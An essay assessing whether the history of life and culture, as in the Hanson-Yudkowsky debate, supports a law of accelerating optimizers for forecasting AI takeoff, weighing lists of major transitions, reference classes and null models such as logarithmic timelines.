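# Can a Handful of Past Transitions Support a Law of Accelerating Optimizers?

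## What the argument from past optimizers claims

Supporters of the argument from past optimizers use the history of life to forecast how fast artificial intelligence will improve once AI systems design AI systems. They pick out a few events that introduced a new way of producing designs or changed an old one: the start of natural selection, sexual reproduction, human brains with language, and science. They argue that change sped up after each event, so it should speed up again after the next one, an AI able to improve itself. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published the best-known version as a blog post in June 2008. The economist Robin Hanson, who makes his own forecasts from past periods of steady economic growth, replied the same day. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints both pieces and the long exchange that followed.

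Writers still draw on the same history. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) describes technology as following a path analogous to biological evolution. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which discusses the passage from human-level to superhuman AI, lists three ways AI could improve AI (changes to its code, better data, and division of labour among many agents) and matches them with the evolutionary processes behind human intelligence. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* presents AI as the latest "major evolutionary transition". The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry use that term for events in which independent replicators merge into a larger unit, divide labour and gain new ways to store information. Their test differs from Yudkowsky's and produces a somewhat different list of transitions.

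### Optimizers, levels and takeoff

An optimizer, or optimization process, is any process that finds rare, good designs in a large space of possible ones. Yudkowsky's example is a car. If someone jumbled its parts at random, the result would almost certainly not roll, because only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements make a working car. One can measure optimization by how many random tries it would take to do as well. If only one random arrangement in a trillion is as good as a given design, finding that design took about 40 bits of optimization, since 2^40 is roughly a trillion. Natural selection and human thought are the standard examples of optimizers. Yudkowsky says both fit the term only approximately, because neither evolution nor a human being pursues a fully consistent set of goals.

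The object level consists of the things being designed, such as cats, beaver dams and steam engines. The meta level is the process that designs them. In biology before humans, that process was little more than mutation, reproduction and selection, which is far simpler than the anatomy of a single cat. A change on the meta level improves the process that produces cats, rather than a cat itself. In this debate, a transition is a meta-level change that introduces a new optimizer or alters how an existing one works.

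Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and forecasters disagree mainly about its speed. The statistician I. J. Good described a fast takeoff in 1965. He argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better one. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses the term for AI-driven progress that compresses years of advances into months or less.

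Self-improvement need not lead to an explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" for any process in which AI builds better AI, including cases where progress only speeds up by some multiple and cases where the gains fizzle out. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) compares the possibilities to a nuclear pile. If each improvement leads to less than one further improvement of the same size, the process dies away. If it leads to slightly more than one, growth continues at a pace people can follow, and if it leads to many, the result is an explosion, or "hard takeoff". The past transitions are relevant to the forecast only to the extent that they help distinguish these outcomes.

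### Yudkowsky's history of optimization

The argument begins before any optimizer existed. For billions of years after the Big Bang, stars formed and burned out, but a star that burned unusually long did nothing to make the next star burn longer. Then, on Earth, some molecule or ring of chemicals began to copy itself, with errors. Some of the faulty copies were better at copying, so they became common and produced variants of their own. This process is a search, because it moves from one good design to its neighbours and keeps what works. Yudkowsky thinks we should expect natural selection to be slow, because it arose by accident and nothing had tuned it beforehand. He estimates that it needs millions of years to produce a complex new design.

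Very occasionally, selection produced something that changed how selection itself worked. Cells enclosed groups of genes, which then survived or perished together. DNA separated the store of information from the moving machinery and copied it more faithfully. Sex recombined the genes of two parents. Yudkowsky thinks any good programmer would come up with tricks like these within ten minutes. They were enough to divide the history of life into epochs only because the process they improved was so inefficient.

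Animal brains also search for solutions, but for hundreds of millions of years they had little effect. What a cat learns is lost when it dies, and a beaver cannot work out how to build a hive. Human brains, by contrast, could produce an enormous range of artefacts, and people passed on their skills through language and later writing, so each generation started from the designs of the last. A programmer can now design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

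Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* (2008) tries to show how strange this would have looked beforehand. It is a dialogue between a Believer and a Skeptic who have watched evolution but never seen an intelligence. The Skeptic supposes that brains might be 50% faster than natural selection. The Believer's boldest forecast is that, a billion years from now, brains will design a thousand-part machine in as little as a decade.

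Yudkowsky counts writing and science, which come next, as meta-level inventions because they change how people think, but he regards the change as shallow. People today have the same brain regions as the first farmers. The person who first proved Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, did not start reasoning by it as a result. Yudkowsky calls the brain a protected level because it designs inventions that barely change its own design.

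An AI that could rewrite its own program would have no such level. The machine code, and ultimately the laws of physics, would stay fixed, but they do none of the searching, and the AI could redesign everything that does. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. At a constant speed *v*, the distance covered is *vt*, which grows linearly with time. If the speed is instead proportional to the distance already covered, the distance grows exponentially. He argues that human history so far resembles the linear case because the optimizer runs in the background at a steady rate, whereas a self-rewriting AI would feed its output back into its own speed. He adds that an AI below some threshold would be too weak to improve itself, like a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain.

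He did not present any of this as proof. He calls the June essay "mere analogic reasoning", good at best for qualitative predictions. In the Hanson and Yudkowsky volume, he explains that he is willing to say that things should speed up at some point, but not that a doubling time should fall by half. When a reader asked how *Surprised by Brains* was more than a surface analogy, he answered that it was a surface analogy, and that if it proved anything, the debate would be over.

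In this story, acceleration can also happen without a meta-level cause, which many retellings miss. In *Life's Story Continues* (2008), Yudkowsky breaks the speed of an optimizer into three parts: how good the nearby untried designs are, how large the resources of the search are (such as population or computing power), and how much searching a given amount of resources allows. The last part depends on the optimizer's structure, so a meta-level change acts most directly there. But a rich new region of designs can also speed things up, and he says outright that exponential acceleration is possible without anything meta-level.

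Farming shows how the parts combine. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) treats it as an object-level trick that fed perhaps a hundred times as many people. Farming then led to writing, through records of trade and debt, and to specialists who could spend a lifetime on one subject because there was surplus food. Progress from a steady search can look like a sudden jump if one easy improvement happens to expose another.

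### Four claims in one

People who cite this history tend to make four claims together: the transitions happened, faster change followed each of them, the speed-ups form a trend, and a law makes the next speed-up happen. There can be good evidence for one claim and almost none for the next.

Fossils, genomes and archaeology provide the evidence that the events happened, and nobody doubts that sex or writing arose. Whether an event was a transition is harder to decide, because it depends on whether the event changed how designs are found. A historian needs a rule for deciding that before looking at what came afterwards. Yudkowsky's rule is loose; he writes that whether cells reach the meta level is "a matter of taste".

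Showing that change sped up after an event requires a measure of speed that works both before and after it. Counting organisms doesn't work, because a better adaptation can reduce their number. Yudkowsky imagines a new kind of wolf that uses 10% more energy a day and hunts 20% better. If the supply of prey is fixed, the better hunters replace the old ones and the number of wolves falls. He would rather measure how long a new adaptation takes to displace an old one after conditions change. He says he would be surprised if sex had no effect on the velocity of evolution, but he concedes that arguing from this to faster progress in the fossil record is difficult and controversial. Sex might even slow the formation of new species by keeping a population's genes mixed.

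There is at least a rough calculation for human culture. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), Quintin Pope supposes that a brain makes two learning updates a second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. If only a ten-thousandth of what people learn survives into shared culture, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. Pope assumed these rates and did not measure them. The estimated gap is so wide that it is hard to doubt that culture is faster, but the size of the gap is less certain.

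To show a trend rather than a series of separate speed-ups, the same measure has to apply to bacteria exchanging genes and to engineers exchanging drawings. The pattern also has to differ from a null model, a description of what the record would look like if there were no trend. Hanson tried to derive testable predictions from Yudkowsky's story. On his reading, it implies that the largest accelerations came with natural selection and human culture, that cells, sex, writing and science brought much smaller ones, and that other innovations brought smaller ones still. Yudkowsky answered in November 2008 that it had not occurred to him to derive such predictions and that the matter was a lot more complicated. Even if Hanson's ranking is right, it sorts events by kind, and in order of date the speed-ups would run large, small, large, small instead of increasing steadily.

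Much of the dispute depends on a question Hanson asked in the comments under his own June 2008 post: if meta-level changes did not cause past speed-ups, why should anyone expect a future meta-level change to cause one?

A law is a claim about what must happen whenever stated conditions hold, including in cases nobody has seen yet, while a trend is only a pattern in past events. House prices rose for a long time and then fell, as Yudkowsky remarks in the Hanson and Yudkowsky volume, and the fall required no great change in the forces behind them. To support a law of accelerating optimizers, one would have to state its conditions precisely enough to tell whether AI meets them. One would then have to show that the law holds for cases that weren't used to formulate it, or independently confirm the mechanism that is supposed to produce the speed-up.

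Yudkowsky does not claim to have such a law. He distrusts "Laws of Accelerating Change" and objects to extending any trend past the point where its causes change. He argues that history looks like this without recursion, so one should imagine what recursion would add. A defender can say that the argument rests on the mechanism and the cases only illustrate it. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* comes closer to stating a law in saying that recursive improvement will lead directly to the singularity, a period of drastically faster technological advance.

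### Three meanings of acceleration

"Acceleration" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the gaps between transitions get shorter, that change runs faster after each transition than before it, or that the jumps in speed get larger. In a hypothetical example, three planets have each had four transitions, and their inhabitants have somehow counted the useful new designs that appear per million years.

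| Planet | Gaps between transitions (million years) | New designs per million years after each transition | Jump in speed from one period to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800, 400, 200 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | none |
| B | 400, 400, 400 | 1, 10, 50, 100 | ×10, ×5, ×2 |
| C | 200, 400, 800 | 1, 2, 10, 100 | ×2, ×5, ×10 |

On planet A, the transitions get closer together but change doesn't speed up. On planet B, change speeds up each time, although the transitions are evenly spaced and each multiplies the speed by less than the last. On planet C, the jumps grow while the transitions become rarer. Growing jumps imply faster change, because a jump is a rise in speed, but by definition none of these patterns otherwise implies another. Whether the jumps grow can also depend on whether they are measured as ratios or differences. Measured as differences, the jumps on planet B do grow, from 9 to 40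 to 50 designs per million years.

The three quantities support different forecasts. Shrinking gaps are evidence about when the next transition will come. If the patterns continue, the people of planet A can expect theirs in about 100 million years, and can expect it to make no difference to the pace of change. Those of planet B should expect a speed-up, but one smaller than a doubling. Planet C is the only one whose record points to a jump larger than any before it, and the wait there would be long. A forecast that AI takeoff will come soon and be the sharpest speed-up so far needs both shrinking gaps and growing jumps. Yudkowsky's story is mainly about the middle quantity, the pace of change, which he says rises after a change like sex or science ("everything proceeds faster from there").

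### Where the argument is open to attack

In each of these senses, the evidence is about five cases. Five events have only four gaps between them, so redating or dropping one event can change the pattern. Yudkowsky himself noted in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* that he had "a sample size of one" for the step from primate to human.

The people who drew up the list also knew how each case had turned out. Yudkowsky saw this danger in Hanson's work, writing that to use one word for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI "is very nearly to finish your thesis ...". Using "optimizer" for natural selection, human thought and AI similarly comes close to assuming the conclusion. Yudkowsky also acknowledged that he picks his own analogies very carefully, using knowledge that the analogies do not contain.

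The remaining weakness is that nobody compiles a history of optimizers on a planet where replication never started or no animal acquired language. Historians on Earth would therefore find these successes in their past whether such successes are common in the universe or extremely rare. One reader of *Surprised by Brains* pointed out that the Believer gets a lot of help from the fact that humans exist, because at some random earlier time it would have been much harder to say how soon brains would take over. Yudkowsky reasons similarly when he argues that the first replicator must have been very improbable, since otherwise the stars would already be full of life.

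## Which events belong on the list

A forecaster who argues from past cases must first choose which ones to compare with the new case. These cases are called the reference class. The choice is often easy. To predict when a student will finish an essay, one can look up when the same student finished earlier ones. Self-improving AI has no such obvious predecessors, and people who have tried to list the great events in the history of life have chosen very different events.

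*Early evolution without a tree of life* compares three lists of major evolutionary events. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry list eight major transitions. The biochemist Nick Lane lists ten inventions, including photosynthesis, sight, warm blood and death. The biologist Eugene Koonin lists six events, including the origins of viruses and of the basic shapes of proteins. Only the origin of eukaryotes, the cells with a nucleus from which animals, plants and fungi descend, appears explicitly on all three lists. Yudkowsky's list omits it, although Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, calls the divide between eukaryotes and simpler cells the biggest known discontinuity in evolution.

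### Five lists and their rules

Yudkowsky's list comes from his June 2008 essay. Hanson's reply, *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* (2008), adds two more. One covers five dramatic events in the fossil record, which he took from a single source, and the other covers the three most recent jumps in the growth of human population and output. Saberi's *How to Relate Major Transitions in Life and Cognition?* (2025) sets out the eight transitions from Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's 1995 book, a list Szathmáry revised twenty years later.

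| List | Events, in order | Rule for including an event |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's optimizers (2008) | Natural selection; cells, DNA and sex; human brains with language; writing; science | It introduces a process that searches for designs, or changes how such a process works |
| Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's major transitions (1995) | Protocells; chromosomes; DNA and the genetic code; eukaryotes; sex; multicellular organisms; colonies; human societies with language | Independent replicators become able to replicate only as parts of a larger whole, or organisms store and transmit information in a new way |
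| Szathmáry's revision (2015) | Protocells; the genetic code and prokaryotic cells; eukaryotes; plastids; multicellular organisms; eusocial animal societies; human societies with language | The same two criteria |
| Hanson's growth modes (2008) | Humans; farming; industry | Population or output starts to double at a new, much faster rate |
| Hanson's fossil events (2008) | First cells; filamentous prokaryotes; single-celled eukaryotes; sexual eukaryotes; animals | It stands out in the traditional fossil record |

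Prokaryotes are cells without a nucleus, such as bacteria. Plastids, the parts of plant cells that carry out photosynthesis, descend from bacteria that a larger cell engulfed. Eusocial animals, such as ants, live in colonies where most members do not reproduce.

The first three rules pick events by what happened in them, while the rule for growth modes uses what came after. Someone who picks events because growth sped up afterwards cannot then present the speed-ups as a discovery. Hanson's list can still provide evidence about the size and timing of the jumps, which is how he uses it. Yudkowsky's rule avoids this circularity only if the person applying it ignores the events' consequences. Yudkowsky does not entirely ignore them, since he takes biologists' practice of dividing the history of life at events like the origin of sex as a sign of how powerful those events were.

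Two lists can also contain the same date under different names. Writing arrived at roughly the same time as farming, and Hanson reads Yudkowsky as crediting writing with the farming jump and scientific thinking with the industrial one. Hanson disagrees with both. He thinks it more plausible that farming led to writing, since few people could write and what they wrote did little for farming. Scientific thinking appeared in many times and places without much effect, and he guesses that industry needed networks of specialists, which only a large and dense economy could support. The gaps between events are much the same on either account, but the lesson for AI changes, because networks of specialists are a much less obvious precedent than writing or scientific thinking for a program that rewrites itself.

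The fossil list depends on what leaves a trace in rock. Hanson places perhaps two of its five events among Yudkowsky's secondary improvements and none among Yudkowsky's new optimizers. He says the beginning of human culture is far less noticeable than any of the five. Readers of his post objected that human artefacts are very noticeable where they occur and that the large mammals of North America disappeared at about the time people arrived. Hanson acknowledged that the fossil record is too poor for a close match with the biggest innovations.

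### The gaps on two of the lists

Hanson dates the five fossil events to 3.8, 3.5, 1.8, 1.1 and 0.6 billion years ago. The gaps between them are 0.3, 1.7, 0.7 and 0.5 billion years. They shrink from the second onwards, but the second is more than five times as long as the first.

The two oldest dates are also the weakest. The scientists whom Quanta Magazine surveyed for *Life's Big Leaps*, its timeline of major transitions, all stressed that such dates are provisional and much debated. Rocks from the period are scarce, and most have undergone well over 3 billion years of tectonics and weathering, as OpenGeology explains. Cal Poly's Cosmic Evolution Project mentions carbon in 4.1-billion-year-old Australian rocks that some researchers interpret as the remains of life. A 2016 report of 3.7-billion-year-old stromatolites, layered structures built by microbes, in Greenland left many scientists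 incredulous, according to American Scientist's *The Shape of Life* (2018). The filaments have been disputed too. In *No Early Earth Life?*, Hanson quotes an account in which the palaeontologist William Schopf announced 11 types of microfossil from 3.5-billion-year-old rocks in 1993, and a consensus formed around them until Martin Brasier attacked it in 2002.

The fossil list counts against steadily shrinking gaps, but this dispute could reverse that result. Suppose the 3.5-billion-year-old filaments are not fossils and the oldest real ones are 2.7 billion years old, a figure chosen for illustration. The gaps would then be 1.1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 billion years, each 0.2 billion shorter than the last. Any age between 2.5 and 2.8 billion years would also make every gap shorter than the one before it.

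Yudkowsky gave no dates for his optimizers, but we can borrow Hanson's. Natural selection must be at least as old as the first cells, which date to 3.8 billion years ago. Hanson's source dates sexual eukaryotes to 1.1 billion years ago, with a question mark. Hanson dates humans to about 2 million years ago and has given two dates for farming, about 10,000 years ago and 4700 BC. Farming stands in here for writing, and the start of industry, around 1730, stands in for science. The gaps between successive optimizers are 2.7 billion years, 1.1 billion years, about 2 million years, and somewhere between 6,000 and 10,000 years.

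These gaps shrink unevenly. The first is about 2.5 times as long as the second, the second is about 550 times as long as the third, and the third is at least 200 times as long as the fourth. Nearly all of the acceleration comes from human culture, writing and science.

The small decline at the start may not be real either. Szathmáry argues that sex now seems to have arisen with the eukaryotic cell, and possibly earlier in a looser form. Hanson's source dates single-celled eukaryotes to 1.8 billion years ago. If sex is that old, the first two gaps are 2.0 and 1.8 billion years, a small difference given the uncertainty about when the first cells appeared. If they appeared only 3.5 billion years ago, the second gap would be slightly longer than the first.

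Adding human events to the fossil list has the same effect. With humans, farming and industry at the end, the gaps are 0.3, 1.7, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6 billion years, then 2 million years, and finally less than 10,000 years. The two lists disagree about most of biology, but they look alike once each includes the last 2 million years. Hanson has also worked with a list of the critical steps towards intelligent life, chosen for another purpose. He expects these steps to have similar durations (*Must Early Life Be Easy?*, 1998).

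### Whether the major transitions are one kind of event

A law of accelerating optimizers needs events similar enough that what was true of the earlier ones gives a reason to expect the same of the next. Philosophers call such a group a natural kind, meaning that its members are objectively alike rather than arbitrarily grouped. Biologists and philosophers have argued for years over whether even the major transitions form a natural kind.

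The trouble comes from the 1995 book's two criteria, because some events meet both and others meet only one. When single cells formed multicellular organisms, they stopped reproducing independently and also needed a way to pass on to their daughter cells which type of cell to become. But the change from RNA to DNA as the store of genetic information created no larger whole, and neither did language. McShea and Simpson (2011), in *The miscellaneous transitions in evolution*, ask what quantity is supposed to increase along a list that leads to people, and on what scale reptiles score higher than fish and lower than mammals. They compare the idea to the Great Chain of Being, the ancient ranking of organisms from lowest to highest, and treat it as a conjecture that someone would have to make precise.

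In 2016, the philosophers Maureen O'Malley and Russell Powell argued that the framework's events lack unity, that it encourages people to see evolution as a ladder, and that it leaves out important events. The biologist Matthew Herron assessed these criticisms in a series of blog posts, *Time for a revision?*. He rejects the ladder criticism, noting that the 1995 book has a section on "the fallacy of progress" and claims only that some lineages became more complex. He largely accepts the other two. O'Malley and Powell name the oxygenation of the Earth as a missing event, along with the acquisition of mitochondria (which supply a eukaryotic cell's energy) and plastids, both of which began as engulfed bacteria. They also object that the list combines apparently unique events with ones that evolution would probably repeat. Herron sees no harm in that, since nobody knows whether something like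 language would have arisen elsewhere if humans had not developed it.

Szathmáry defends the two criteria as "a feature rather than a bug". In his view, they are separate ideas that tend to go together in practice, because a new kind of whole usually needs a new kind of inheritance to hold it together. He did drop sex from the list, arguing that a mating pair does not become part of a larger organism or give birth to further mating pairs. He added that time would tell whether this was justified.

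In *The Major Transitions in Evolution—A Philosophy-of-Science Perspective* (2022), the philosopher Samir Okasha argues for keeping only the criterion about larger wholes, which removes the genetic code, DNA, sex and language from the list. The remaining events resemble one another, so one can hope for a general theory of them. In *What are the major transitions?* (2020), Herron proposes a similar rule, which counts all events that produce a new population of evolutionary individuals and no others. He notes that this would also enlarge the sample by adding events that earlier lists neglected.

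The stricter definition answers the charge of disunity well. *The Evolution of Complex Multicellularity in Land Plants* gives four uncontroversial cases under it: the first protocells, eukaryotic cells, multicellular organisms and eusocial colonies. These cases somewhat support the idea of acceleration. If we date multicellular life from the first animals, Hanson's fossil dates put the first two gaps at 2.0 and 1.2 billion years. Animal colonies came after the first animals, so the third gap must be under 0.6 billion years. This result depends on using animals for the date, however. Szathmáry counts more than 20 separate origins of multicellular life, and using an earlier one would shorten the second gap and lengthen the third.

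Counting every qualifying event makes the pattern harder to see. About 60 million years ago, an ancestor of the amoeba *Paulinella* engulfed a photosynthetic bacterium and kept it, much as the ancestors of plants had done long before. Szathmáry classes this as a "limited" transition because no vast diversification followed. That criterion may suit a biologist explaining the diversity of life, but in a test of whether transitions speed things up, it excludes a case because nothing sped up afterward.

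### What the stricter rule leaves of the optimizers

Very few of the events on Yudkowsky's list meet Okasha's definition. The origin of cells does, because genes that had copied themselves separately began to reproduce together inside them. Szathmáry notes that the start of natural selection was not an evolutionary transition, since evolution could not happen before the first hereditary replicators existed. DNA does not qualify because it changed only how organisms stored information. Sex is disputed. Okasha and Szathmáry leave it out, while the biologist Richard Michod includes it, although he grants that it differs from multicellularity in several ways.

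The human entries, which produce most of the acceleration, fit the criterion worst. Brains with language, writing and science did not merge free-living organisms into a larger one. Herron remarks that nobody imagines that independently replicating words once combined into paragraphs that replicated collectively. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* also gives human society as its example of an entry that fails the criterion.

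McShea (2023), in *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, doubts that the human case can be saved by treating a society as the new individual. People belong to overlapping families, firms and clubs, so a society has no clear boundary. Societies also seem to evolve mostly by lasting and growing, whereas complex adaptations come from selection among units that reproduce. A person's role is usually reversible, unlike that of a cell in a body. Finally, the members of a new whole tend to lose parts, as mitochondria lost many of their genes, but humans show little sign of this. McShea doubts that human societies belong on the same list as the other events, though he does not deny that they were a major event.

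A self-improving AI would not obviously qualify either, since a program that rewrites itself is not a union of independent replicators. Anyone who calls AI the latest major evolutionary transition, as Antikythera does, would have to say which replicators are merging. The definition that makes the past cases most alike therefore does not clearly cover self-improving AI, which is the case the law is meant to predict.

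Defenders could instead draw on Saberi, who treats evolutionary and cognitive transitions as separate kinds with different criteria and no members in common. He thinks at least two existing accounts of cognitive transitions are coherent. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka sort these transitions by new forms of learning, while Andrew Barron, Marta Halina and Colin Klein sort them by changes in how nervous systems process information. A forecaster could reasonably compare AI with events like these, but would then have to drop natural selection, cells and sex from the list, along with nearly 4 billion years of history. On Saberi's division, Yudkowsky's list starts with evolutionary transitions and ends with cognitive ones, and the gaps between events shrink sharply at about the point where the kind changes.

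Yudkowsky could answer that each of his events changed how good designs are found, a similarity the biologists were not looking for. *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, by Barron and his colleagues, partly supports this. It treats the major transitions as events that changed how evolution works and what could evolve afterwards, which is close to what Yudkowsky means by the meta level. The reply is fair, because two events can be alike for one purpose and not for another. But the word "search" has to cover at least as wide a range as "information" does in the 1995 book, where it applies to both genes and sentences, and Saberi objects that "information" means something different in each case.

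### Reference class tennis

When an event fits several reference classes, each side can choose the one that favours it. Yudkowsky calls this "reference class tennis", and *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) gives three examples. A Less Wrong contributor writing as taw had classed the intelligence explosion with beliefs that a new world is coming, none of which, taw alleged, had ever come true. Hanson groups the next great change with animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and so expects the whole economy to speed up. Yudkowsky says that if he had to play, he would choose huge changes in the nature of optimization. That class has only two earlier members, the step from nonlife to life and the step from evolutionary to human design, and would suggest that people who expect things to go on roughly as before end up far too conservative.

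No outcome can prove anyone's choice of precedent wrong, because each possible outcome has a precedent. If one AI advances far beyond the rest of the world, Yudkowsky can compare it to the origin of life. If the whole economy accelerates, Hanson can cite farming. If nothing happens, taw can compare the forecast to the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel.

Prediction from a reference class works in some settings. Forecasters who use this method, called the outside view, look at how similar cases turned out and set aside what seems special about the new one. Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas on average, while people who only gave a date expected to finish 4 days before. Both groups finished about 3 days before. Japanese students who expected to finish essays 10 days before the deadline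 finished 1 day before it, as they said they had with earlier essays.

Yudkowsky thinks predicting from past cases works for a student's essays because the same student writes many of them under much the same conditions, so a new essay resembles the old ones as closely as they resemble each other. The origin of life, the invention of farming and a program that rewrites itself are not similar in this way. He would rather reason about causes than argue over which events belong on the list, even if that supports only vague predictions.

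Hanson replied in the comments that he had never rested his case on one projection. He sees the inside and outside views as ends of a scale, and thinks the issue is whether a forecaster's concepts have a good record. He had made the same point in 2008 against Yudkowsky's theory, which was new and untested, whereas he relied on well-established ideas about innovation from the social sciences. A good record is a reason to prefer some classes to others, but it is a better reason to include farming and industry than animal brains, because Hanson measures the growth of brains by size and the growth of farming societies by population, and no established body of social science connects the two.

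The dispute predates both posts. In a 2005 mailing-list exchange, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a correspondent proposed using past predictions of supposedly unprecedented events as a reference class and counting how many came true. Yudkowsky answered that if no reference class is immediately obvious, forecasters cannot make one up and call the result an outside view. His objection applies to every list in the table, including his own.

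### Choosing a list before seeing the dates

Forecasters have to choose which events to include, but they can do so before they know what answer their choice will give. The first step is to write an inclusion rule that describes what happens in an event without mentioning its consequences, which excludes words like "important" and "major." They should also specify in the rule whether repeated events count once or every time, and whether an event dates from its first appearance or from when it became common. The level of detail should be the same throughout. If writing counts as a separate event from language, comparable refinements in the genetics of bacteria should count too.

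Next, somebody who does not know the dates should apply the rule. Most people know the rough order of the events, so the organizer has to disguise them. One way is to collect every event on the published lists, including the longer milestone lists of Theodore Modis and Ray Kurzweil, and describe each in a few sentences without its name or date. The description "one cell engulfs another, and the two begin to reproduce together" fits mitochondria, plastids and *Paulinella* equally well, so a judge would have to accept or reject all three. Two judges should work separately. If they often disagree, the rule is too vague, and the organizer should rewrite it before anyone looks at the dates.

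The last step is to report the gaps and speed-ups for every defensible list, including those that don't fit the pattern. *Multitudinous outside views*, by a superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments), similarly recommends consulting many reference classes for AI timelines, since a dozen researchers would suggest at least a dozen. The lists of events are not independent, though. If ten lists accelerate because all ten end with farming and industry, they amount to one piece of evidence.

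The example of sex shows how much a blind judge might change the list. If the rule admitted any new way of combining genes from different individuals, gene exchange between bacteria would qualify. Szathmáry thinks this exchange helped complete the genetic code, which would place it near the start of cellular life. If it replaced sexual eukaryotes on Yudkowsky's list, the first gap would be a few hundred million years at most, and the second gap, from then to the first humans, would be more than 3 billion years.

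## Whether the shrinking gaps are more than chance and selective memory

Even a forecaster who chooses the list fairly has to ask how often five events would show shrinking gaps if nothing were speeding up. The answer depends on the null model. The simplest one scatters events at random through time, while a more realistic one accounts for how people remember the past and draw timelines.

### Events at random times

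Suppose five events each fall at a random moment in the last 3.8 billion years, with every moment equally likely. The four gaps between the events are then equally likely to come in any order. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders, and only one runs from longest to shortest, so the probability of steadily shrinking gaps is 1/24, or about 4%.

That would be some evidence of acceleration if someone had fixed the list in advance, but it means much less if the list-maker could choose the events. Suppose there are ten candidate events, as many as on Nick Lane's list of evolution's great inventions, and they also fall at random. There are (10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 252 ways to pick five of them. Each of these lists has a 1/24 chance of having steadily shrinking gaps, so on average 252/24 = 10.5 of them will have such gaps even though nothing is accelerating. The lists overlap,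 so the number varies a lot from one set of ten events to another, but a writer who wants an accelerating list can often find one.

Random timing does not explain how much the gaps shrink, though. Writing and science, two of the five entries on Yudkowsky's list, arrived in the last 300,000 years. An event timed at random over 3.8 billion years has a probability of 300,000 / 3,800,000,000, or about 0.000079, of falling in that period. For a list fixed in advance, there are ten ways to pick two events out of five, so the probability that at least two fall there is about 10 × 0.000079², or 6 in 100 million.

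Chance remains an unlikely explanation even if the two recent events were chosen from ten candidates. Ten events make 45 pairs, which raises the probability of finding two events in the last 300,000 years to only about 3 in 10 million. Those years are one part in 12,700 of the whole period, so we should expect two events that recent only if there were about 25,000 candidates. A list-maker with that many candidates could produce Yudkowsky's dates by preferring recent events.

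### Events on a logarithmic timeline

People who draw timelines have a practical reason to prefer recent events. If one centimetre stands for 100 million years, the 5,000 years since the first writing take up less than a thousandth of a millimetre. To fit both the origin of life and the printing press on one page, people usually use a logarithmic timeline, on which 10, 100 and 1,000 years ago are evenly spaced.

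The blog post *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) shows that the gaps on such a timeline shrink automatically if the list-maker fills it evenly. Let *t* be the age of an event, meaning the number of years between it and the present. Equal steps on a logarithmic scale mean that each event is *r* times as old as the next one, where *r* is the same for every pair. The next event therefore has age *t*/*r*, and the gap between them is

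*t* − *t*/*r* = *t*(1 − 1/*r*).

The part in brackets is constant, so each gap is a fixed share of the event's age. Since each event is *r* times younger than the one before, each gap is also *r* times shorter than the last.

In the five-event case, the first event is set at 3.8 billion years ago and the last at 400 years ago, around the beginning of modern science. The first is therefore 3.8 billion / 400 = 9.5 million times as old as the last. The age is divided by the same factor, *r*, at each of the four steps between them, so *r* is the fourth root of 9.5 million, or about 55.5. The table compares the result with Yudkowsky's list, using Hanson's dates.

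| Invented event, years ago | Gap to the next (years) | Event on Yudkowsky's list, years ago | Gap to the next (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 billion | 3.73 billion | Natural selection, 3.8 billion | 2.7 billion |
| 68.4 million | 67.2 million | Sex, 1.1 billion | 1.1 billion |
| 1.23 million | 1.21 million | Human brains, 2 million | 2 million |
| 22,200 | 21,800 | Writing, 6,700 to 10,000 | 6,000 to 10,000 |
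| 400 | | Science, about 300 | |

The invented gaps shrink about 55-fold each time. Two of the invented events also fall in the last 300,000 years, which was almost impossible under random timing. But the calculation assumes nothing about the pace of change. Even if important events had happened at a steady rate since life began, someone who picked these five from among them would still report a dramatic acceleration.

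Yudkowsky's dates are less regular than the invented ones, but gaps can shrink even when the dates are irregular. Every event on his list is less than half as old as the one before it, so the gap between the two is longer than all the time that has passed since. The next gap has to fit into that remaining time, so it must be shorter. Anyone who chooses events spaced this way will find shrinking gaps, whatever the events are.

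This explanation implies that nearly all the major events are missing from every list. If events as important as writing and science came at a steady rate, two in the last 300,000 years would mean about 25,000 since life began. Some could be missing because most changes in the chemistry of bacteria left no trace in the rocks, but it is hard to believe that thousands of inventions comparable to sex have gone unnoticed.

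A stronger objection is that writing and science don't belong in the same class as sex, and that they seem so important because they are close to us. This is hard to refute without a measure of importance, which Yudkowsky's rule does not provide.

### The charts of cosmic milestones

Other writers have used much longer lists, which ought to make the pattern easier to test. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis assembled the best-known collection in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), which combined 13 lists with a total of 302 dates. His sources included the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, which compresses the history of the universe into one year. He used clusters of dates to derive 28 "canonical" milestones, from the big bang to the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome.

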